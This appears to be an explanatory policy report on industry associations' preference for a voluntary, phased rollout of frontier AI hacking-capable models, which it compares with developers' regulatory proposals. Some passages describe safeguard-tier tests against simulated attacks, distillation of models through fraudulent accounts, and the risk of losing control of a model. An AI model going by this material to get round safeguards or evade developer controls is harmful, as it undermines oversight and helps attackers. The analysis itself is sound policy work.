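# Why industry associations prefer a voluntary, coordinated rollout of AI security tools to binding rules

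## What changed in 2026, and who speaks for the industry?

A frontier AI cybersecurity system is an AI model that finds or exploits software flaws far better than the tools already in wide use. In 2026 leading AI companies began to hold such models back from the general public and give them first to selected defenders, a practice known as phased rollout. That raised questions about who should choose the defenders, how long their lead should last and whether governments should have a say. In September the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, responded with *Cybersecurity Professionals First* (2026). The paper calls for a "voluntary public-private partnership" to run the rollout, which companies could join or leave without legal penalty. This position is slightly odd, because the new models can break into products made by BSA's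 members, and the potential victims of a dangerous product often ask for strict rules on its makers.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

All software contains mistakes, and some let an outsider do things the owner never intended. Security specialists call these vulnerabilities. The glossary of NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists more than a dozen official definitions of *vulnerability*, most of which describe a weakness that somebody could exploit. An exploit is the code or series of steps that uses the weakness, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the weakness.

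*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. For 27 years, its networking code skipped a check on incoming messages. This vulnerability did no harm as long as nobody noticed it. The exploit was a specially built message that would crash any machine receiving it. OpenBSD's maintainers have since issued a patch, but affected machines remain vulnerable until the people who run them install it.

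Attackers therefore get two openings. The first is a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and that therefore has no patch. Once the maker publishes a patch, the flaw becomes an N-day, and attackers can still exploit it on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch. The time between a patch's publication and its widespread installation is called the patch gap. It is dangerous because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call the patch "a roadmap to the bug".

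Defenders were already losing this race before the events of 2026. The average time between a patch and the first attack on the flaw it repairs fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025, according to Google data reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that attackers, on average, struck before a patch existed. The average covers only flaws that were attacked, and a few very early attacks will lower it, so plenty of patches still arrive in time. Even so, attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the break-ins that Google's incident-response firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, more than through any other method, as Kutscher (2026) reported in *M-Trends 2026*. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting arm, did not blame AI for that year's breaches and attributed most of them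 to ordinary human and organisational failures.

### The April 2026 release

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use it to find and fix flaws in important software, as would more than 40 other groups that build or maintain such software. Anthropic limited access because the model was much better at exploiting flaws than earlier ones. Its previous best model had turned a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Carlini and colleagues, who ran the comparison, had not trained the model for this. The skill was a by-product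 of getting better at code and reasoning, so any company that builds a good enough coding model should expect the same problem. They thought such models would favour defenders in the long run, but that attackers could gain first if AI companies were careless about release.

Until then, releasing a model had been mainly a commercial decision. Now the order in which people got access could determine who found a flaw first, and a single company had drawn up the list. The announcement "set off alarm bells across Silicon Valley and Washington", according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, and by June the president had signed an order seeking voluntary review of new models. OpenAI had already named the first members of its own restricted programme on 16 April, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

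By the April announcement, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, because human experts check the serious reports before passing them on and maintainers can handle only so many. In June, Anthropic reported that the model could turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours instead of weeks (Axios, *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, 2026). A head start with the model lets defenders find more flaws, but when they publish a fix, users may now have much less time to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Any phased rollout has to account for the slow human work of repair as well as who has access to the model.

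### What a trade association is, and how it makes up its mind

A trade association is an organisation that companies in one industry fund to speak for them to governments and set common practices. Wilse-Samson's *Trade Associations and Business Organization* explains such associations as a response to a collective action problem. Suppose a bill would cost each of a hundred software firms a million dollars. Defeating it would help all hundred, including those that never paid for a lobbyist, so each firm has a reason to let the others pay, which economists call the free-rider problem. Associations get round it partly by offering benefits only to paying members, such as early warning of new bills and a vote on what the association will say.

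BSA's *Form 990*, its tax return for the year to September 2024, puts revenue at $29.3 million. Membership dues brought in $16.2 million and settlements another $10.2 million. The settlements evidently came from BSA's other line of work, pursuing businesses that use software without a licence (it took about 3,200 such actions that year). BSA can hardly object to binding rules as such, since about a third of its income seems to depend on enforcing copyright law against other companies.

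The dues buy influence, since members in the top tier have a right to a board seat and with it "a direct voice in making policy decisions". The board had 35 voting directors. According to BSA (2025), the firms that joined that tier most recently are Amadeus, Avalara, Cohesity, PTC and Veeam. They sell products such as travel booking systems, tax software and data backup, and none is known for building frontier AI models.

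An industry association's members want different things, and those angered by its position can stop paying dues, so associations tend to soften drafts until no important member objects. The members with the most to lose object hardest, and the text moves towards what they will accept. A company that builds AI models that can break into software, a company that sells security tools and a company that only fears being hacked would each write a different law for such models. All three can accept a voluntary scheme, because any of them can stay out. The way associations work would therefore lead them to favour voluntary arrangements to some degree, whatever the merits.

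Large members probably have more influence in this process. *One Voice, But Whose Voice?* (2013) followed 148 major associations over time and found that their spending rose when the profits of the four largest firms in the industry fell, but was unrelated to the profits of the industry as a whole. Spending is an indirect measure of who sets the agenda, but the finding fits an insider's account in The Loop's *The representative capacity of European umbrella groups*. A representative of one European association guessed that 30 to 40% of members get involved in all or many of its policy positions, and that these are mostly the largest or best resourced.

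An association's position is also poor evidence of what any one member thinks. When a health-care business group appeared to support the American Health Care Act, a bill then before Congress, the Star Tribune contacted the group's Minnesota members for *That trade group endorsement?* Most did not reply, and others said only that they had taken no position. Companies often find this separation useful because the group takes the criticism for them.

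### The main US bodies

Six associations matter most here:

- BSA represents makers of business software.
- TechNet brings together chief executives and senior managers of technology companies, from start-ups to the giants.
- The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) speaks for internet, computing and communications firms, including some of the largest online platforms.
- NetChoice represents online businesses such as social networks and marketplaces, and often sues states over their internet laws.
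- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents businesses of every size and sector, most of them outside technology.
- The Cybersecurity Coalition represents companies that sell security products and services.

The Frontier Model Forum's members develop the most advanced AI models, and the Forum exists mainly to work on the safety of those models. Its *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which member firms tell each other about threats, dangerous capabilities (including offensive hacking) and "vulnerabilities", meaning weaknesses in the AI models themselves, such as tricks that get round a model's safeguards. The Forum's membership overlaps with BSA's, since Microsoft helped found the Forum and has long belonged to BSA. But when BSA proposes rules for phased rollout, it speaks largely for companies that would receive the models, whereas the Forum's members would have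 to provide them.

### From one company's choice to binding law

"Voluntary" and "mandatory" are the ends of a scale, and most of the real proposals lie somewhere between them.

| Option | Who sets the terms | What a company loses by ignoring them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company decides alone | The company | Reputation, perhaps customers | Anthropic's choice of partners in April 2026 |
| Voluntary scheme | Companies, often with a government | Its place in the scheme | BSA's proposed partnership |
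| Voluntary scheme with legal rewards | Companies and government, with a law that adds the reward | The reward, such as protection from some lawsuits | The 2015 US law that shields firms sharing data on cyber threats |
| Self-regulation under a public supervisor | An industry body, with a regulator's approval | Money in fines, or the right to trade | FINRA, which polices US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission |
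| Binding rule | A legislature or regulator | Money in penalties, or permission to sell | The European Union's AI Act |

The biggest difference is between the third and fourth rows. A company can leave a scheme with legal rewards and be no worse off than if the scheme had never existed, but a stockbroker who leaves FINRA generally has to stop working as a broker. Trade associations can fall on either side of that line, since lobbying and running an industry's own rulebook are closely related. *Business Collective Action* (Buchanan, 2025) reviews both as concerted efforts by competing firms.

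A government that buys a lot of software, or controls what a company may export, can make a programme that is voluntary on paper very hard to refuse. This is called de facto licensing, which means the company needs the government's consent although no law requires it.

### Competing explanations

Associations say they want the second or third row and resist the last because coordination works. They argue that if several AI companies and a government agree on the stages of a release, defenders get a usable head start, and that a flexible scheme can keep up with models that improve every few months. This could be their main reason only if phased rollout achieved things that separate company decisions do not, and if voluntary schemes had a decent record of delivering after attention moved on.

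Less flattering explanations are based on what else the associations ask for. They could use a national voluntary scheme to argue for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, and so remove stricter rules in places like California. The scheme could also limit lawsuits if Congress attached a safe harbor, a provision that protects companies from specified claims as long as they meet set conditions. If the associations have these motives, their campaigns should show it, because an association that cared only about getting models to defenders would have little reason to bring up state legislatures or jury awards in the same campaign.

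BSA's criteria for early access may also favour established firms over newcomers. BSA (2026) says that organisations should be "established actors in defensive cybersecurity". That is a sensible way to keep a dangerous tool out of the wrong hands, but it also describes many of the companies that already dominate the market. A start-up with a better product but no track record would have to wait. Judging whether the criteria mainly improve security or protect established firms would require evidence about who actually gets access.

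The last explanation is in tension with the others. Some in the industry fear that a government will set up a voluntary test, customers and insurers will begin to expect it, and a few years later a legislature will write it into law. That fear gives them reason to oppose voluntary coordination too, at least when a government runs it, and the associations do not all agree on this point.

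## What exactly are the associations asking for?

BSA's *Cybersecurity Professionals First*, published on 9 September 2026, is the most detailed of the associations' proposals. It contains a short argument and a 23-point checklist. Ten points describe how the partnership should work, and thirteen are questions to ask about an organisation that wants early access. Each point has a code such as PD.TR-3, in the style of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary checklist that many companies already use to manage security risks.

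The proposal responds to the way individual developers have so far decided, case by case, who may use their strongest models. BSA argues that outsiders struggle to understand these decisions and that developers may overlook other people's interests. Press reports give this complaint some support. By early June Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments, and OpenAI was vetting security researchers before letting them use a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. Security vendors and operators of critical infrastructure were rushing to get access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

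### How the partnership would work

The partnership would first decide which systems need a phased rollout. BSA expects most AI security tools to fall outside this group, because they speed up existing work without changing the balance between attackers and defenders. A system would come into scope if it was much better than available tools at finding, ranking or exploiting flaws on its own and at scale. BSA sets no numerical threshold for this. In a July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA (2026) was more exacting, asking that any frontier safety law cover only models that used a great deal of computing power and also proved dangerous in an evaluation. Companies can leave a voluntary scheme, so they have less reason to fight over a precise boundary. But the partnership would still need one, and the developer of a borderline model would have a financial stake in the decision.

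The partnership would then judge each applicant on what BSA calls stewardship, capability and impact. Stewardship is about trust, and covers the applicant's legal record, security certifications, owners, any ties to a "country of concern" and ability to keep outsiders away from the model. Capability covers technical skill, resources and experience of working with software makers, open-source projects and researchers to get flaws fixed. Impact covers whether the applicant protects critical infrastructure or widely used technology, how many people depend on it, and whether anyone else would benefit from its access.

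BSA gives these factors no weights and no pass mark, and says that no formula could replace a judgement of the whole case. That seems right for some applicants, such as a few volunteers who maintain code that thousands of companies rely on. They would do badly on resources and very well on reach, and a points system might shut them out. (BSA also asks the partnership to look for ways round barriers such as cost, and to support work on open-source software.) But without a formula, two fair-minded panels could easily disagree about the same applicant, and a rejected applicant would find it hard to show that the partnership had made a mistake.

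Many organisations might never use the model directly. One of BSA's two goals is to spread the new abilities through the security platforms that companies already run. A hospital chain, for example, could benefit because its security supplier had early access. This would make good use of scarce expertise and would also suit BSA members such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which sell such platforms.

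Applicants would know how to apply, which criteria the partnership uses and how long it expects the early phase to last. The partnership would also have to explain its refusals. BSA sets no maximum length for the early phase, so applicants and others waiting for the model would have only an estimate of when it will end.

The final step is to remove a system from scope. BSA describes frontier status as "inherently temporary" and wants the partnership to do this promptly once equivalent or nearly equivalent systems become available. Without such a rule, a developer could be holding back a product while its rivals sold theirs freely.

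### What BSA leaves open

"The partnership" would make every important choice in this process, but BSA does not say who would sit on it or how it would reach decisions. It says only that governments, AI developers and the cybersecurity community should set it up together. In its launch announcement, BSA said that government, security professionals and operators of critical infrastructure would work together, and did not mention developers. Membership matters because a security company with a seat could end up judging a competitor's application, and BSA proposes no rule against that.

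It is also unclear whether the partnership's decisions would bind the developer that owns the model. A developer might refuse to serve an approved organisation, perhaps because the two compete, or quietly give access to a rejected one. BSA proposes no penalty for either. Rejected applicants would have no appeal, and BSA describes no way for the partnership to withdraw access from an organisation that misused the model.

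BSA does not say what should happen when a developer ignores the partnership, but its rule for removing restrictions implies an awkward answer. If three companies hold back their models and a fourth, outside the scheme, releases an equally capable one to everybody, the early phase ends for all three because equivalent systems are now available. This is sensible, since attackers already have the tool, but it means that the least cooperative frontier developer would determine how long a head start defenders get.

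These gaps may be understandable in an opening proposal, written before any government had agreed to take part. The thin case for making the partnership voluntary is harder to excuse. BSA compares its partnership with today's case-by-case decisions but never with a law that would require the same steps. The closest BSA comes to arguing against a law is saying that the scheme should not constrain innovation and that a system's frontier status soon passes. A statute that named particular systems would go out of date quickly, but Congress could tell an agency to keep the list current, an option BSA does not discuss.

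### How the request took shape

At least one large BSA member, Microsoft, had endorsed the idea months earlier. On 1 May, its *From capability to responsibility* (2026) described "phased and controlled access" as part of responsible release and presented the company's work with Anthropic in Project Glasswing as a practical model.

Two weeks later, on 14 May, ten associations, including BSA, TechNet and the Cybersecurity Coalition, signed the American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). Others represent community banks, health-care companies, chemical distributors and makers of electrical equipment, so the signatories represented many potential victims of AI-assisted attacks as well as companies that sell technology. They welcomed Project Glasswing and asked the Trump administration to work with AI companies on "voluntary development,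 testing, and deployment practices". They mainly wanted AI developers to test models together with government and exchange information about threats. They did not ask for a staged release or for criteria to decide who goes first.

Much of the letter is about other things, including the rules companies already face after a breach. The associations want the government to streamline these rules and revisit a Securities and Exchange Commission regulation that requires listed companies to tell investors about a breach within four business days of deciding it is material. They argue that companies must meet overlapping deadlines, definitions and formats for different federal agencies, and that a surge of AI-discovered flaws will further strain security teams that are already stretched. This is plausible, though they give no figures for the burden. A weaker disclosure rule would also have a downside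 for investors, which the associations do not discuss.

They also asked Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits when they share data on threats. Congress had let it expire the year before, according to Security Boulevard's *Trade Groups Urge Faster Federal Action to Address AI-Driven Cyber Risks*. As with their request about incident reporting, the associations would rather companies tell the government about attacks voluntarily, with legal protection, than be required to report them by a deadline.

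The associations were more willing to accept binding requirements for others. They wanted the administration to require public bodies to analyse their exposure to frontier AI and install real-time detection based on machine learning. They also wanted it to instruct federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to consolidate their security tools. These proposals would create obligations for some customers of the Cybersecurity Coalition's members, who sell products of this kind, but none for AI developers.

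On 1 June, BSA built on the general support for Glasswing with its own proposal. In *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models* (2026), Aaron Cooper, BSA's head of global policy, called for a voluntary, phased rollout that was structured, transparent and globally aligned. He argued that informal decisions would not scale as more companies built such models. He cited the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI and the partnership between the American and British governments' AI testing bodies as examples of successful cooperation.

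The next day President Trump signed his executive order, which set up a voluntary partnership between government, AI developers and infrastructure providers. The order encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access and expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). BSA (2026) welcomed the order the same day. Because its post came only a day before the order, BSA was probably backing a policy already on its way more than proposing a new one. Its preference for a voluntary scheme may therefore partly reflect what this administration was prepared to offer.

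By September BSA had added the questions for applicants, the explanations for refusals, the rule for removing systems and a fourth principle, predictability. It had also added the emphasis on security platforms, which appeared in the July letter. There, BSA told senators that language models would never be a complete security product and needed to work within layers of other defences.

BSA has since made the request to other governments. In October, BSA (2026) included priority access for security professionals in its global cyber agenda for 2027, which sets out priorities for governments generally. In *AI, Sovereignty, and Security*, Krishnamoorthy and Young (2026) propose the same idea to India and ask it to harmonise incident reporting. It is unclear whether Indian organisations would qualify, because the September checklist opens the partnership to organisations with headquarters in "like-minded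 jurisdictions", and BSA does not define the term or say who would draw up the list.

### The duties they would accept

The associations' requests are compatible with some binding law. In January, before Mythos Preview appeared, Craig Albright's post for BSA, *Preemption With Precision* (2026), accepted that Congress could impose "clear, mandatory obligations" on developers of frontier models that pose certain serious risks. Developers would have to write a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage those risks, and disclose relevant information about it. California and New York had already passed similar laws, and BSA's condition was that a federal law should replace state laws on the same issue. The post added that Congress could set voluntary expectations for disclosure and exempt companies that met them from state transparency duties.

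BSA became more guarded as legislation approached. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) write in *US Federal* that the draft includes reporting duties for frontier developers, compulsory outside audits, possible civil penalties and the preemption of some state laws. BSA (2026) called the draft credible and praised its plans for research, workforce training and information sharing. It reserved comment on definitions, thresholds, audits and reporting, the parts that would most affect how strict the law is.

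The July letter gave some idea of those comments. BSA agreed that rules might be appropriate for models posing "material national security risks", including advanced cyberattacks. It said that any incident reports Congress required should cover only a narrow set of events, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and go to a single national body. BSA opposed any routine duty to send regulators information about AI systems, arguing that regular reporting is burdensome and could expose trade secrets. Instead, it wanted regulators to ask for documents when they suspect a violation. Leaks are a real risk for a model that can break into software, but a regulator that hears from a developer only after something has gone wrong can do little to stop a dangerous release.

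TechNet was more positive about federal evaluation in its response to the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan developed from their larger draft and introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). TechNet's chief executive, Linda Moore, said the country needed a federal framework for evaluating national security risks, but she did not endorse the bill or say whether developers should have to submit to evaluation.

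BSA would accept laws that require developers to describe their safety practices and, in narrow cases, report incidents. In these documents, it never accepts a legal duty that would affect when a model is released or who gets it first.

### Some developers ask for more

BSA's July letter lists OpenAI, but not Anthropic, as a member, yet OpenAI has asked for considerably more law than BSA has. On 2 June OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI wants Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, and then require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. Developers would publish the findings and how they responded. They would also pay for yearly outside audits, report serious incidents and face enforceable consequences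 for not complying. Like BSA, OpenAI wants the federal law to preempt state laws on the same risks.

The evaluation would have limited force because CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's blueprint, points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. She also warns that Congress could override state laws at once, before methods exist for evaluating some of the risks, which would leave a period with neither state rules nor a working federal system.

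Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) went further and proposed compulsory testing for catastrophic risks, outside evaluators and accountability to government. Quartz (2026) reported that the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Under the proposal, the government could delay or block releases that posed catastrophic risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Trump's executive order should make testing mandatory, including for cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

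*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that in November Amodei published five principles for AI legislation and warned against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the chance of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers will delay it at signs of trouble, either by choice or because they have to. BSA's partnership would rely only on developers' voluntary cooperation.

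| | What the law would require of frontier developers | Who would have the last word on release |
|---|---|---|
| BSA | A safety framework, some disclosure and, at most, narrow incident reports | The developer |
| TechNet | Unspecified, within a federal framework for evaluating security risks | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Government evaluation before release, yearly audits, incident reports | The developer, after the evaluation or once its deadline has passed |
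| Anthropic | Testing for catastrophic risks, outside evaluators, continuing disclosure | The developer, unless the government steps in |

Anthropic has its own interest in regulation. Amodei's essay describes steps the company has already taken voluntarily towards his principles, and a company that already takes such steps loses little when the law requires its competitors to take them too. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, but a developer's support for regulation is no more impartial as evidence than an association's resistance to it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton expects them to be more willing to pass a law, even against a reluctant White House.

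Compliance costs alone do not explain why BSA asks for less than these developers. Few of the 44 companies on its July list build models near Anthropic's thresholds, so most would never have to submit one for testing. They might still worry about delays to products that depend on frontier models, or expect a law written for a few large developers to cover smaller ones later. The July letter gives some support to the second explanation, since in it BSA warned the senators against broad requirements that would stifle innovation in less advanced models.

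The developers' proposals also address a different problem from BSA's. The kind of evaluation OpenAI wants would show how dangerous a model is and might lead its developer to add safeguards, but it would not settle which hospitals, banks or software maintainers should get the model first. Congress could require such an evaluation and still leave early access to a voluntary partnership.

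## What can a coordinated rollout do that separate decisions cannot?

Anthropic and OpenAI already give selected defenders early access to their strongest models through separate programmes, so early access doesn't require the kind of partnership BSA wants. The best argument for coordination is that a company can decide when to release its own model but not when its competitors release theirs. Defenders lose their head start as soon as anyone releases an equally capable model to the public.

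### How the two programmes work

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries to the roughly 50 that had started Project Glasswing in April, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before it got access to the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

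In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second scheme, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on its less dangerous models. Ordinary customers get models with safeguards that block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers with fewer restrictions. The lowest tier, Defense, unlocks tasks such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. The Red Team tier adds authorised attacks on a client's systems to find their weaknesses. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and covers organisations that test power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic vets those organisations together with the US government, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026).

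Todd (2026), in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports Anthropic's tests of the tiers on simulated multi-stage attacks. The safeguards stopped the ordinary version at the first prompt every time and the Defense version in 46 of 50 attempts. The Red Team version was never blocked and completed 34 of 50 attacks, as many as the model completed without safeguards. Anthropic can therefore phase a rollout by selling everyone the same model and varying what it will do, rather than withholding the model from some people. The defenders' head start then lasts only as long as the blocks do.

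OpenAI's programme for vetted users, Trusted Access for Cyber, works in a similar way. OpenAI still forbids these users to steal data, make or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. It has also committed $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. In April it gave a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, so that they could test the model's hacking skills and safeguards.

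### What defenders have found

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, Reuters reports, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. Reviewers have so far rated more than 33,000 of them critical or high in severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered. Anthropic thinks the real impact is at least five times higher, but those that replied may be the ones that used the model most.

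Anthropic reported that by late May the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous model.

Mythos Preview is also finding flaws in code that Anthropic's partners do not own. Anthropic scans open-source projects itself and publishes a dashboard that tracks the results (Anthropic, 2026). By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to the maintainers of 680 projects, including some reports that no outside firm had checked.

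### What they have fixed

Maintainers had patched 629 of those 5,087 flaws, about one in eight. The share was lower in May, when they had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. But the number of reported flaws still unpatched has risen since then from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

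Much less is known about the partners' own repairs. Fewer than half of those surveyed said how many flaws they had patched, according to Todd. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products quietly. The open-source figures may therefore understate the overall rate of repair, since volunteers maintain many of those projects, while a company can order its engineers to fix its own code.

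Critics doubt the figures as well as the pace. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the lack of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic withheld details and asked for trust (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic's reason, that publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers, is fair, but without the details nobody outside can check the biggest numbers.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings and seven times as many duplicates. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that other researchers are finding the flaws first. That part of the criticism looks mistaken, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that an entry marked as a duplicate repeats another of Anthropic's own findings.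 The gap between 217 and 629 fixes is harder to explain. The ledger covers only part of the findings and reveals their details in stages, which may account for some of it.

VulnCheck's example of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, is more damaging. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanner, accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to judge the other nine. Every wrong report takes time a maintainer could have spent on a patch. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Attackers exploit few flaws of any origin, so the number of fixes is a poor guide to how many attacks a programme has prevented.

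OpenAI reports far more repairs, but the figures are hard to compare. Its Codex Security service had scanned 30,000 codebases by June, and software had judged more than 500,000 findings to be fixed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them*. Human reviewers had marked about 70,000 as fixed, CyberMaterial reports. Both figures mostly concern a scanning product, so they are weak evidence of what restricted access achieved. Defenders can do a lot of repair work without the most dangerous models. Anthropic said in May that customers had used one of its publicly available models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

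### A simple model of the head start

A head start is useful only if defenders fix flaws before it ends. Suppose, purely for illustration, that restricted access reveals a set of flaws on day zero and that defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every 60 days. The share they have fixed after *t* days is then

1 − 0.5^(*t*/60).

That gives 29% after 30 days, 65% after 90 and 88% after 180. Each month adds less than the one before.

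The available evidence suggests that the assumed 60 days is optimistic. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, which organisations have the strongest reason to fix. In data from 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of open critical and high-severity flaws were over 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). If new flaws appeared at a steady rate and firms fixed half of the remaining ones every 60 days, only about 35% of open flaws would be that old. Many organisations evidently fix some flaws quickly and leave others for a very long time.

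Anthropic's open-source reports look slower still. Under the 60-day assumption, maintainers would have patched more than 1,300 of the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May before 2 November. They had actually patched 629, including flaws reported later. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the earlier group, the time needed to halve the remainder would be about 260 days. (The true figure may be shorter, since some reports were wrong and Anthropic probably misses some patches.)

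| Time to fix half of the remaining flaws | Fixed after 30 days | After 90 days | After 120 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days (illustration) | 29% | 65% | 75% | 88% |
| 87 days (median for exploited flaws) | 21% | 51% | 62% | 76% |
| 260 days (rough figure for Anthropic's open-source reports) | 8% | 21% | 27% | 38% |

The model treats all flaws as equally important, although one flaw in a popular operating system may matter more than a hundred in obscure programs. It also ignores the fact that an attacker may need only one way in, so fixing 88% of the flaws does not prevent 88% of the attacks. The open-source figures count patches that maintainers have published, which users still have to install.

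In the model, the result depends only on the length of the head start divided by the time it takes to halve the remaining flaws, so doubling the speed of repair does as much good as doubling the delay. AI companies can pay for faster repair without agreeing on a release date. For example, OpenAI's Patch the Planet project has security researchers check findings and remove duplicates before maintainers see them, and it proposed 64 code changes in its first week, according to CyberMaterial.

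Some coordination would also help reduce duplicate bug reports. Two companies that scan the same popular project will often find the same bugs and send them to the same tired volunteers. In September VulnCheck found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Companies could divide up the projects or compare lists before reporting bugs, which would be much easier to agree on than holding back a product.

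### One release ends everyone's head start

Suppose one American company holds back its model from day zero, a second reaches the same level and releases on day 30, and a foreign developer catches up and releases on day 120. Defenders will have fixed 29% of the flaws by day 30. If the two American companies had agreed to wait, defenders would have had until day 120 and fixed 75%, which the first company could not achieve on its own, however long it waited.

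A company that delays a release gives up sales, while the benefit of the delay goes to everyone who uses software, including its rivals' customers. If it expects a rival to release next week, waiting achieves almost nothing and still costs money. A company that is willing to wait alongside the others may therefore release early because it doubts that they will wait, and an agreement could remove that doubt.

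An agreement among American companies can extend the head start only until a developer outside the agreement catches up. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, recently testified that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12 to 18 months to 4 to 6 months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, trailed closed models in cyber capability by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Both estimates appear in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

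At the illustrative rate of repair, 75% of the flaws would be fixed in four months and about 91% in seven. On the slower open-source figures, only 27% to 43% would be fixed in that time. Four to seven months after the April announcement is between early August and early November 2026. If the British estimate is right, the head start that Anthropic created with Mythos Preview was over, or nearly over, when the November dashboard showed that one in eight reported open-source flaws had been patched.

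Releasing a model can also shorten the lead over the closest competitor, who can distill it by training a new model on its answers and so acquire much of its skill at lower cost. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) reports that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The original model's safeguards do not reliably carry over to the copy, and anyone can cheaply train them out of an open-weight model. Keeping a model to trusted partners for a while may therefore extend the lead by months as well as make use of it. But Chinese labs need access to only one of several comparable American models, so this benefit also depends on companies acting together.

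### Why an agreement to wait is legally risky

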